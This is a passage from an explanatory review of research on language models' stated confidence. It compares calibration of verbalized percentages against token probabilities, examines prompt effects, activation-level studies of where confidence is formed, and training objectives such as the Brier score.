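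In this study, tuning also made stated percentages much less calibrated. It raised their average ECE from 0.393 to 0.608, whereas in the study by Proskurina and colleagues their ECE fell. The results probably differ mainly because the models rated different sets of answers. Suppose a model states 90% for everything. If it rates only its own answers and 80% of them are right, its ECE is 0.10. If it rates all four options of every question, 25% are right and its ECE is 0.65. Tuning that raises stated confidence for all answers can therefore improve calibration in one study and worsen it in another.

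The letter figures may cover only the chosen option, although the paper describes them as covering all four. A model that is right 58% of the time and always certain would have an ECE of about 0.21 if all four options counted, and 0.42 if only the chosen letter did. The reported value for Gemma 3 4B is 0.421, close to the second figure. If only the chosen letter was scored, the letters didn't have the built-in advantage described earlier for the base models. But the comparison would still be uneven, because the letter scores would cover answers that are mostly right and the stated percentages would cover options that are mostly wrong.

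Tuning doesn't always make answer probabilities less calibrated. Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 open models, including eight pairs of base and tuned versions, on 500 requests to a voice assistant. The models chose each request's purpose from a list of 60. The tuned version had a higher ECE in five pairs and a lower ECE in three. In those three, ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.396 to 0.329 for Llama-3.1-8B.

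Proskurina and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that tuning raised the ECE on all three question sets. So the effect of tuning depends on the task and the measurement as well as the model. The models in the voice-assistant study wrote out their answers, and the confidence score was the probability of the whole string, which falls as an answer gets longer. Ganesh and colleagues also warn that a model can have a low ECE because it is usually wrong and rarely confident. They didn't measure stated confidence, so their study can't show which score is better.

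### The same answer after different prompts

Even when both scores rate the same answer, the comparison depends on the text before that answer. Kim and Kang measured this effect in 20 settings, testing five tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They gave each model the prompt that Tian and colleagues had used to ask for a short guess and a probability. As in their test of base models, they then kept the guess, its stated probability and its marking fixed, and changed only the text before the guess.

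In the bare version, the guess follows the question and the word "Answer:". In the original version, it follows the full request for a guess and a probability, then the word "Guess:" at the start of the reply, where the model first produced it. The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

| Confidence score | Average score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
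| Token probability, original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | not reported | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The token probability ranks answers barely better than chance when measured after the bare question, so stated confidence looks clearly better. But when measured after the original prompt, the token probability ranks them better than stated confidence does. Switching to the original prompt raised the token AUROC in all 20 settings. Rescaling the scores without changing their order would leave AUROC unchanged, so the prompt must have changed how the token probabilities ranked the answers.

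The average ECE of the token probability was almost the same in both versions, but the token probability was usually too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Its average was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The overall averages were 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. An accuracy of 0.44 is equally far from both, so the original prompt should tend to give better ECE when accuracy is higher than that and worse ECE when it is lower. The results roughly fit this. The original prompt gave better ECE in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50% and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

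These opposite movements cancel in the averages, so Kim and Kang also measured how far the gap in ECE between stated confidence and token probability moved within each setting. It moved by 0.287 on average, compared with an average gap size of 0.304 after the bare question. The score with the lower ECE switched in eight of the 20 settings, counting only cases where the lead was statistically clear in both versions. The score with the higher AUROC also switched in eight settings.

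The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, where the ECE difference changed by 0.306 to 0.359. The effect was smaller in base models, whose token AUROC rose in only nine of 20 settings.

### Why the prompt changes the token probability

Kim and Kang changed the prompt one part at a time to find out which part caused the effect. The stated confidence and its AUROC of 0.702 stayed fixed throughout.

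| Prompt | Start of the reply | Token AUROC | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | "Answer:" | 0.549 | 0.185 |
| Request for a short guess only | "Answer:" | 0.722 | 0.562 |
| Full request without the part about probability | "Answer:" | 0.742 | 0.608 |
| Full request for a guess and a probability | "Answer:" | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Full request for a guess and a probability | "Guess:" | 0.757 | 0.732 |

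Most of the change came from asking for a short guess, while asking for a probability had little effect on the ranking. The effect of each part depends on the order in which the parts change, so Kim and Kang don't assign any part a fixed share of the total.

Paraphrases are the likely explanation, since an assistant may well answer a bare question in a full sentence. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives Canberra a total probability of 0.9 over all wordings, and gives its best guess for an obscure year 0.4. If it words the first answer as just the name 5% of the time, and the second as just the year 50% of the time, those strings have probabilities of 0.045 and 0.20, so the less probable answer ranks higher. An instruction to give only a short guess removes most of the other wordings and brings the string probabilities close to 0.9 and 0.4.

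Results on multiple-choice questions support this explanation. Even the bare prompt required the models to reply with only a letter, so few other wordings could compete. The ECE difference changed by only 0.071 on average, and by 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B, the only model where the change stayed large. The AUROC ranking of the two scores never reversed.

A selection effect may also partly explain why the token probability looks overconfident after the original prompt. The models always chose their most probable next token, so their guesses tend to have high probabilities after the prompt that produced them. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers using a prompt that asked only for a short guess. The two sets had almost the same average token probability after the bare question, but after the original prompt, the average was 0.187 higher for the answers that prompt had produced.

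### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Kim and Kang conclude that researchers must compute both scores for the same answer and judge that answer the same way for both. Some studies instead compute the token probability of the reference answer, because it is already in the dataset. When Kim and Kang did this with the original prompt, the average token probability fell from 0.732 to 0.273 and the ECE difference changed by 0.224.

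The rule for marking answers can also favour one score. Requiring an exact match with the reference lowered accuracy by about 11 points. With the bare question, the token probability was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was above it, so the stricter rule brought accuracy closer to the token probability and further from stated confidence. This moved the ECE difference by 0.181 in favour of the token probability. With the original prompt, both scores were above accuracy, so the stricter rule worsened the calibration of both and the difference moved by only 0.005.

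No prompt gives a neutral token probability, but some prompts suit a given use better than others. If a system will use the score to decide whether to show its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend measuring the score after the prompt that produced the answer. Any cutoff or recalibration has to be based on scores measured after that same prompt. The same answers had an average score of 0.149 in one context and 0.732 in the other, so a cutoff of 0.5 chosen in one would be useless in the other.

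Their review of 12 published studies suggests that the literature has not made equivalent comparisons. The studies contain 15 comparisons between stated confidence and a probability-based score, but they specify the text that came before the scored answer for only 11. Of those 11, six used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five used one that did.

This problem affects the 2023 result less than it would affect a comparison based on bare questions, because Tian and colleagues drew their samples with a prompt that asked only for a short guess. When Kim and Kang moved from a prompt of that kind to the full request, the ECE difference changed by only 0.113, with no clear reversals. But with the 2023 prompt and smaller open models, stated confidence had the higher average ECE whichever text came before the answer. The 2023 finding therefore holds for particular models and questions and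 doesn't extend to tuned models in general.

Reporting AUROC alongside ECE is also important. If Wagner and Abend are right, a high ECE is unsurprising for a tuned model's answer probabilities. But the token AUROC of 0.757 shows that these probabilities can still carry useful information about correctness, at least when the prompt leaves little room for paraphrase.

### Stated confidence in commercial models

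Users of commercial assistants often have no access to token probabilities, so the accuracy of the stated confidence matters most to them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, older chat models and two versions of Llama 3.1. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the newest systems.

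Across all the question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. All but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on SciQ and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, where they did very well.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that confidence follows accuracy only loosely. If accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 60% on hard ones, while stated confidence falls only from 90% to 80%, the model goes from underconfident to overconfident. The overall gap between 88% and 79% therefore depends on how many hard questions the researchers included.

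Question format can have the same effect. The SciQ questions in this study came with answer options. When Kim and Kang asked SciQ questions without options, all five of their models stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. Kim and Kang also used different and mostly smaller models, so the format may not explain the whole contrast.

Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached. It must guess their age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from US government life tables. A guess for a man who has reached 80 is almost certain to be within 20 years of the truth, while a guess for a young adult is very likely to be off by more than one year.

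| LifeEval averages | Correct probability of the guess | Stated confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 |

The slope measures how quickly overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. A model that made the best possible guesses but always stated the same confidence would have a slope of 1, because its accuracy would fall while its confidence stayed fixed. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average stated confidence of 79.8%, so its confidence seems to have depended little on the difficulty of the question. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a slope of 0.053. On the hardest questions, which allowed an error of only one year, the models as a group stated 34.2% when the correct figure was 9.6%.

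The reasoning models' results show that a tuned model can state accurate probabilities on some tasks. However, LifeEval asks about an outside event whose probability a model can estimate from population statistics, and the explicit-report view is most convincing for questions of this kind. The models were overconfident on the law school puzzles, where they had to judge whether their own reasoning had gone wrong.

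## What the stated number is computed from

Calibration tests compare a stated number with how often the answers are right, but they don't show how the model produced it. A model that always writes 90% might be copying confident authors, or it might be overstating a reasonable internal estimate. To find out which, researchers have traced stated confidence back to training text, changed the prompt while keeping the answer fixed, and altered a model's activations while it runs.

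A resemblance between models' stated confidence and people's is the weakest evidence that models imitate people, because poor self-assessment or rewards for sounding sure can also produce high numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues that found models' stated confidence to be too high, potentially because models imitate the way people express uncertainty.

### Tracing stated confidence to training text

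If a model imitates when it states its confidence, researchers might be able to find the texts it learned from. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried this in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* with a method called TracVC. They mainly studied OLMo models, whose training data is public. The model answers a question and then, in a second turn, gives the probability that its answer is right. A keyword search of the training data finds ten texts that resemble the question and answer, and ten that resemble the request for a probability and the model's reply.

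The next step estimates how much each text influenced the model. The gradient of the log loss on a text describes how small changes to the model's parameters would change that loss. Xia and colleagues compute one gradient for the training text and one for the whole exchange (question, answer, request and stated number), using only the parameters that represent tokens at the model's input. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

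influence = (*g*ₜ · *g*ₑ) / (|*g*ₜ| |*g*ₑ|)

Here *g*ₜ is the gradient for the training text and *g*ₑ is the gradient for the exchange. A score near 1 means a small training step on the text would also make the exchange more probable, and a score near 0 means the step would barely change the exchange's probability.

Ten texts of each kind give 100 pairs per question. Xia and colleagues count the pairs in which the text about the question's content has the higher score, and divide by the number in which the text about confidence does. A ratio above 1 means that content had more influence. These are the ratios for three tuned models over five question sets, with the last column converting the combined ratio into a share of pairs:

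| Tuned model | Pre-training texts | Later training texts | Both | Pairs won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may be copying superficial expressions of certainty. However, the other two models have ratios above 1, and none of the three is far from an even split. The ratios also conflict with other summaries of the same scores. For OLMo2-13B, the content texts had more influence on average. For OLMo-7B, whose ratio is above 1, the most influential text was usually a pre-training text about confidence.

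A more serious problem is that the combined ratios barely change, to 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17, when the stated number is left out of the exchange. A measure that hardly changes without the number can't show much about where the number came from, though Xia and colleagues take this result as a sign that their method is robust. The question, answer and request probably account for most of the exchange's gradient because they make up most of the exchange.

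Xia and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. A keyword search misses texts that express the same idea in different words, and ten texts are a tiny part of the training data. A text can be about both the question and confidence. Gradient similarity only roughly predicts how retraining the model without a given text would change it.

Even a perfect version of the method would not show whether a model is imitating or assessing its own answers, because either kind of model could have a ratio above or below 1. A model that assesses its own answers still has to learn from other texts how people write probabilities, and one that imitates could learn from railway histories how sure railway historians sound.

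### The same answer from a different speaker

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. Tuned models read a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user or the assistant. They put the same answer in either the user's message or the assistant's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer is equally likely to be correct in both versions.

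They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, with six tuned models. Every model was more confident when the answer appeared as the assistant's own:

| Type of confidence | Average increase | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.0 | 31.2 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 1.5 | 35.4 |
| Stated phrase | 26.8 points | 2.5 | 46.1 |

The effect also appears outside multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, the average increases ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2 also gave higher confidence to the assistant's answers on MMLU, by 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases. The wording of the request could explain some of the difference for percentages, because one version used "your answer" and the other used "the answer".

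If the stated number depended only on whether the answer was right, it would not change with the speaker. The imitation view can explain the change, because people who give an answer usually believe it, while people who ask someone about an answer often doubt it. But rewards for confident replies could also teach a model to sound sure of whatever the assistant has said. The experiment can't separate these causes because it used the chat format and tuned models. The result is evidence against sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) as the main influence, since sycophancy would make models more confident in the user's answers.

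Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer self-consistency as an explanation: if the model gave an answer, it must have been confident in it, or it would have given another. This is close to the error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion, in which a model treats its own choice as evidence about the world. The inference is even less justified here because the researchers chose the answers, and three quarters of the MMLU options were wrong.

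The researchers recommend showing the model its own answer as if the user had proposed it. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. Most of the options they scored there were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced ECE. But average ECE also fell by 0.063 to 0.181 on the three other question sets, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on scoring every option.

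### How much a correct answer raises confidence

In another test, Kim and Kang kept the speaker the same and changed the answer. They used the same five tuned models and four question sets as in their study of how prompts affect token probabilities. They inserted an answer after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. They didn't tell the model where the answer came from.

| Answers compared | Difference in stated confidence |
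|---|---|
| Reference answer over another model's wrong answer | 5.6 points |
| Standard spelling of a correct answer over another accepted spelling | 11.4 points |
| The model's own wrong answer over another model's wrong answer | 4.4 points |

The reference answer got more confidence than the wrong one in only 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. The models could reject obviously unsuitable answers, since the correct answer to a different question got an average confidence of only 18.3%.

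The comparison of spellings uses TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer. The form to which the models gave higher confidence matched 77% of their own correct answers, while the alternative matched 18%. Stated confidence may therefore depend partly on how familiar the wording is.

The small advantage of correct answers need not be a failure of self-assessment, because a model may lack the knowledge to identify the right answer. If a model estimates that a station opened in 1871, when it actually opened in 1874, a faithful report of that estimate should give more confidence in 1871 than in 1874. On questions the models had answered wrongly, their own answers and the reference answers got about the same confidence. The test doesn't show whether a model lacked the knowledge or had it and failed to report it.

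Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the effect of spelling. A model that recognises two forms as equivalent has no basis for rating one more likely to be right. But some models may not have recognised the less common form, so even this result doesn't show that they failed to use an internal estimate.

### When the model forms its confidence

The best evidence for self-assessment comes from changing activations inside a model. Kumaran and five colleagues at Google DeepMind did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google DeepMind develops. Their prompt contains, in order, a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a colon, after which the model writes its rating.

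The model could work out its confidence at the final colon, where it has to give the rating, or earlier. A transformer can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so activations at the line break, which comes before the request for a rating, can't reflect that request. If those activations still determine the rating, the model must have computed something relevant to confidence without being asked.

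In one experiment, the researchers calculated the typical difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it while the model processed other questions. This change raised or lowered the stated confidence when made at the line break, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. The same change had no effect at the token after the line break or the one just before the answer.

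The researchers also removed information about the answer by replacing the activations of its tokens with averages from other questions. On questions where the model had been confident, its confidence rating fell to the lowest level. When they restored the original activations at the line break alone, the rating partly recovered. Restoring those at the next token had no effect.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break carried confidence in the answer or information about its content. They copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Copying in the other direction raised it, and copying between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

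Finally, they used a shorter prompt and blocked the connections through which the model reads earlier tokens:

| Connection blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | about 10%, the same as for a control token |
| From the final colon to the line break | about 21% |
| From the line break to the answer | about 20% |

These results suggest that the model gathers information from the answer at the line break and reads it from there when it writes the rating. In the longer prompt, blocking the connection to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information reached the colon through the hundred or more tokens in between. The line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and on mathematics and MMLU questions. Disrupting the line break alone had little effect in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, apparently because its written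 reasoning also carried the information.

The experiments are strong evidence that the rating depends on something the model computed before anyone asked for it, but the model could still be imitating how people express confidence. Training with log loss favors activations that help predict any later text, not only the next token. People often follow an answer with a hedge, a correction or a further claim, so a model could predict how sure the writer will sound and store that prediction immediately after the answer.

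### What token probabilities leave unexplained

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence is simply a readout of the answer's token probabilities. They measured how much of the variance in the ratings each source of information could explain, where 0% means predicting no better than always giving the average rating and 100% means predicting perfectly. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%, while activations at the line break explained 38%. In another analysis in the paper, the activations explained about 75%, so the size of their share is uncertain, but both estimates are far above 10%.

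A plain readout of token probabilities therefore can't account for most of the variation in stated confidence. This is a problem for the simplest self-assessment view, but not for the imitation view, which denies that the model reads its confidence from those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues see it as support for their second-order account, in which stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer.

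The additional information may not be about whether the answer is correct. If people write more confidently about sport than about chemistry and a model copies this habit, activations that encode the subject will help predict the model's stated confidence, even if its answers on both subjects are equally likely to be right. Explaining more of the variance in stated confidence therefore doesn't show that it is a better estimate of correctness.

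The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. If stated confidence combined all the information in the token probabilities with further evidence about correctness, it should have done better than the average log-probability.

However, an AUROC of 0.71 is higher than one would expect if the stated number were only a noisy copy of the token probabilities. The correlation between the two was only 0.32, and if the scores were roughly normally distributed, a noisy copy with that correlation would have an AUROC of about 0.58. Stated confidence therefore seems to carry some information about correctness that these token-probability measures don't capture.

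This information could come from evaluating the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues suggest. It could also come from the difficulty of the question, since imitation alone gave an AUROC of 0.59 in the earlier example of easy and hard questions.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If a confidence phrase were only a learned way of talking, it might have little connection to the model's other behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for a connection between confidence and the decision to leave a question unanswered. They gave four tuned models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, adjusted by temperature scaling, and asked separately for a confidence rating. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

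GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain as a fifth option, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its first-round answer probability was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty or subject.

In all four models, stated confidence and answer probability each helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for the other. The two scores were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

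So stated confidence and abstention seem to share a cause beyond the answer probability. That cause may be an estimate of correctness or a cue the model has learned to associate with doubt. For example, an obscure name in a question could make a model both write a low number and abstain. The researchers accounted for the question's difficulty and general meaning, which makes such explanations less likely but can't rule out every cue.

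The researchers also changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B directly. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed the activations strongly toward low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed strongly toward high confidence. This is weaker evidence about stated confidence than the size of the effect suggests, because they found the direction of the push by comparing questions on the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option. Pushing toward a larger gap should make the model abstain less almost by construction.

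The push also lowered accuracy only modestly. Gemma went from answering 33.5% of the questions to answering 93%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If it had been abstaining mainly on questions it would get wrong, its accuracy should have fallen much further.

Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence. But those activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the answer probability. Activations can thus predict a model's stated confidence fairly well while revealing little about whether its answer is right.

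This 39% seems to conflict with the other Gemma experiments, in which activations just before the answer explained only about 20% of the variance and altering them had no effect. The difference in question format is a plausible reason. A model given four options in the prompt can evaluate them before it answers, but on an open trivia question it has no answer to evaluate until it has written one.

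### Components that inflate the number

A model might form a useful estimate and then exaggerate it when writing a number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts that might do this in the tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99.

Just before a model writes a number, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. Zhao and colleagues took the average logit for a set of high numbers (70 to 99) and subtracted the average for a set of low ones (0 to 30). A larger difference means the model is more inclined to state high confidence.

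They then took questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answers with the correct ones. For some questions, this sharply reduced the gap, and the researchers used these cases to trace which components produced the original high confidence. They found a small group of components, mainly in the middle and later layers, that was much the same across all three question sets. The most important connections made up less than 0.6% of those in the model, but removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap.

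Partly cancelling the effect of ten of these components made the stated numbers much better calibrated. For Qwen on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure facts, the ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 and the Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130. The improvement was smaller on MMLU, where the ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188 at best.

A low ECE after such a change doesn't always mean the model has become good at judging its answers. For Llama on PopQA, replacing the components' activations with averages lowered the ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. If 20% of the answers were right, a program that stated 20% for every answer would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Relabelling Llama's stated numbers without changing its activations gave a slightly lower ECE, 0.008. The intervention is therefore more useful as evidence about where the high numbers come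 from than as a way to correct them.

To check whether the components respond to truth, Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements for Qwen's wrong answers. For example, Qwen had given "architect" as Henry Feilden's occupation:

| Replacement | Example | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
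| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 |

All four replacements reduced the gap by a similar amount, and the tracing method found mostly the same components each time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components express confidence in the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is true. This agrees with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding of higher confidence in the assistant's own answers.

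But the result doesn't show that the components work independently of the model's own estimate of correctness. If the model wrongly gave "architect" a high probability of being correct, a faithful report would give all four replacements lower confidence. The researchers had also selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, they traced the effect to a different group of components, and the two groups' top tens had no components in common. A better test of exaggeration would use answers for which the model's internal estimate was low but its stated confidence was high.

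One plausible account combines these findings with those of Kumaran and colleagues. A model may evaluate its answer soon after writing it, and later components may then turn that evaluation into a number that is usually too high. The self-assessment view would then be right about where some of the information comes from. The imitation view could explain how the model learned to convert that information into a number, but so could rewards for sounding sure. This account has not been confirmed. Both studies included a version of Qwen2.5-7B, but neither traced a path from the evaluation at the line break to the components that inflate the number.

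### An experiment that would separate the views

Most of these studies used tuned models, whose stated confidence may reflect pre-training, example replies and rewards. Repeating the activation experiments on base models would show whether the evaluation that follows the answer is present before tuning, but not whether it concerns the model's own accuracy or the way authors write.

Training a base model on invented facts could separate these possibilities. Suppose the training text describes imaginary railway stations. For half of them, the opening date appears in 50 documents, so the model can learn it. For the other half, it appears in only one, so the model usually can't recall it. Independently of this, authors always write "certain" after the dates of northern stations and "I think" after those of southern ones. Researchers then ask for each station's date, mention its region, and let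 the model add a confidence phrase:

| Station | If the phrase follows authors' habits | If the phrase follows the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Northern, date in 50 documents | "certain" | "certain" |
| Northern, date in one document | "certain" | "I think" |
| Southern, date in 50 documents | "I think" | "certain" |
| Southern, date in one document | "I think" | "I think" |

Northern stations whose dates are rarely mentioned and southern stations whose dates are well documented would distinguish the two views. A model's behavior could also fall between them, for example if it wrote "certain" after most northern dates but more often after the well-documented ones. The stations whose dates are rarely mentioned should appear in many other documents that don't give the date. Otherwise the model might write "certain" just because a station's name was familiar.

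Researchers could copy activations at the line break from text about one station to text about another, as Kumaran and colleagues did. If copying from a well-documented southern station to a rarely documented southern one made the model write "certain", the activations would carry information about what the model knows. If only copying between regions changed the phrase, they would carry a prediction of how authors write. Repeating the test after each stage of tuning would show whether training on example replies or rewards changes what the activations carry.

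## What happens when training scores the stated number

Pre-training never compares a stated confidence with whether the model's own answer is right. Developers can add that comparison later by letting the model answer, checking the answer, and penalizing a stated number that was too high or too low. If the imitation view is right about the cause of bad stated confidence, this training should help a great deal.

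### Three objectives for the same date

In the railway example, the model's top date is right 30% of the time, while authors write "certain" after 80% of their dates. Suppose developers ask the model for a date and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and then look up the real date. They charge a penalty of (*c* − 1)² if the model was right and *c*² if it was wrong, which is the Brier score for a single answer. The average penalty is

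0.3(1 − *c*)² + 0.7*c*²

Its slope is 2*c* − 0.6, which is zero at *c* = 0.3. Stating 30% costs 0.21 on average, and stating 100% costs 0.7. The best thing for the model to write therefore depends on the training objective:

| Training objective | What it compares | Best stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on authors' text | The model's prediction with the author's phrase | "certain", with probability 0.8 |
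| Reward for right answers only | The model's date with the real date | Anything |
| Squared error on the number | The stated number with whether the model's date was right | 30% |

Squared error also rewards a model for distinguishing its more reliable dates from its less reliable ones. If the model could recognise that half of its dates have a 50% chance of being right and the other half a 10% chance, stating those two numbers would lower the average penalty from 0.21 to 0.17.

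A reward for right answers alone doesn't depend on *c*, so the model earns 0.3 points per date on average whether it states 30% or 100%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with this kind of reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The trained model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly. When the researchers asked for its confidence, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that always stated 100% would get the same results. The reward here ignored wording, so this failure can occur without a reward model that prefers confident wording.

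### The first test, on arithmetic

Lin and colleagues believed their 2022 experiments were the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They chose arithmetic because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so copying human confidence would not make the model calibrated. Arithmetic also let them generate as many questions as they wanted and vary the difficulty, for example by adding digits.

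"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" divided 21 kinds of problem into narrower sub-tasks and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each. The share it got right became the confidence label for every answer in that sub-task. For example, if GPT-3 got 19% of a certain kind of rounding problem right, the training text put "Confidence: 19%" after each of its answers to those problems, including the right ones.

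The researchers then trained GPT-3 on this text with ordinary log loss, which was easier to do through OpenAI's service than reinforcement learning. The loss was the same as in pre-training, but GPT-3 was now imitating text in which the number after each answer was based on how often GPT-3 itself had been right.

All the training questions involved addition, subtraction or similar tasks with one right answer. One test set, Multiply-divide, contained harder problems, such as finding remainders. The other, Multi-answer, contained questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3 found these easier. Its median accuracy across question types was 65%, compared with 21% in training. The researchers kept GPT-3's original answers throughout and measured only the confidence scores. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the Brier score multiplied by 100:

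| Confidence score | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Answer probability, without training | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| P(True), after training | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| The same number for every answer | 34.1 | 15.3 |

The stated number was clearly best on Multi-answer, but the answer probability was at a disadvantage there because probability is split among the many correct answers, as it is among paraphrases. On Multiply-divide, where each question has one right answer, the answer probability did much better than the stated number, which was no better than a constant.

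The choice of training questions also mattered. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on Multiply-divide instead, its stated numbers scored 36.3 on Multi-answer, barely better than the answer probability. GPT-3 got so many of the training questions wrong that few labels were above 50%, and it seemed to write only numbers it had seen as labels.

Another version used five arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", instead of numbers, because the names worked slightly better than words such as "lowest" and "high". GPT-3 could not have learned from human authors that "sam" means a particular level of confidence, so the training must have created that connection.

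Lin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 had only learned that long numbers are hard. They trained a simple statistical model to predict confidence from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It scored 29.7 on Multi-answer and 17.7 on Multiply-divide, worse than GPT-3's stated confidence on both. So these cues can't fully explain the result, although GPT-3 may have used similar ones.

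In the most informative experiment, the researchers put up to 50 labelled examples in GPT-3's prompt instead of training it, choosing new ones at random for each question. GPT-3 started out poorly calibrated, began to improve at about 25 examples, and with 50 was almost as well calibrated as after training on more than 2,500. Fifty examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, so GPT-3 probably didn't learn from them which problems it gets wrong. More likely, it already had information related to its accuracy and learned from the examples what the number should express. However, the researchers averaged GPT-3's five most probable numbers in this test, so the result describes its probabilities and not quite what a user would read.

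### Scoring each answer separately

Giving every answer in a sub-task the same label can penalize a model for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose GPT-3 answers two questions from a sub-task and gets one right, so both answers are labeled 50%. If the model stated 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one, it would be perfectly accurate, but the training loss would penalize it. Lin and colleagues stopped training when they saw that the real error in the stated confidence had stopped falling while the loss continued to fall.

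Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid group labels by applying the Brier score to the confidence tokens directly. The model answers a question and then assigns a probability *q*ᵢ to each possible confidence *i* from 0 to 100. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one,

loss = Σ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)²

This is the average squared error the model would make if it picked its number at random from these probabilities. For the railway dates, the token "90" has an average squared error of 0.57 and the token "30" has 0.21, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on "30". Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss is lowest when the model always writes the available number closest to its real chance of being right. Wagner and Abend recommend this kind of explicit report.

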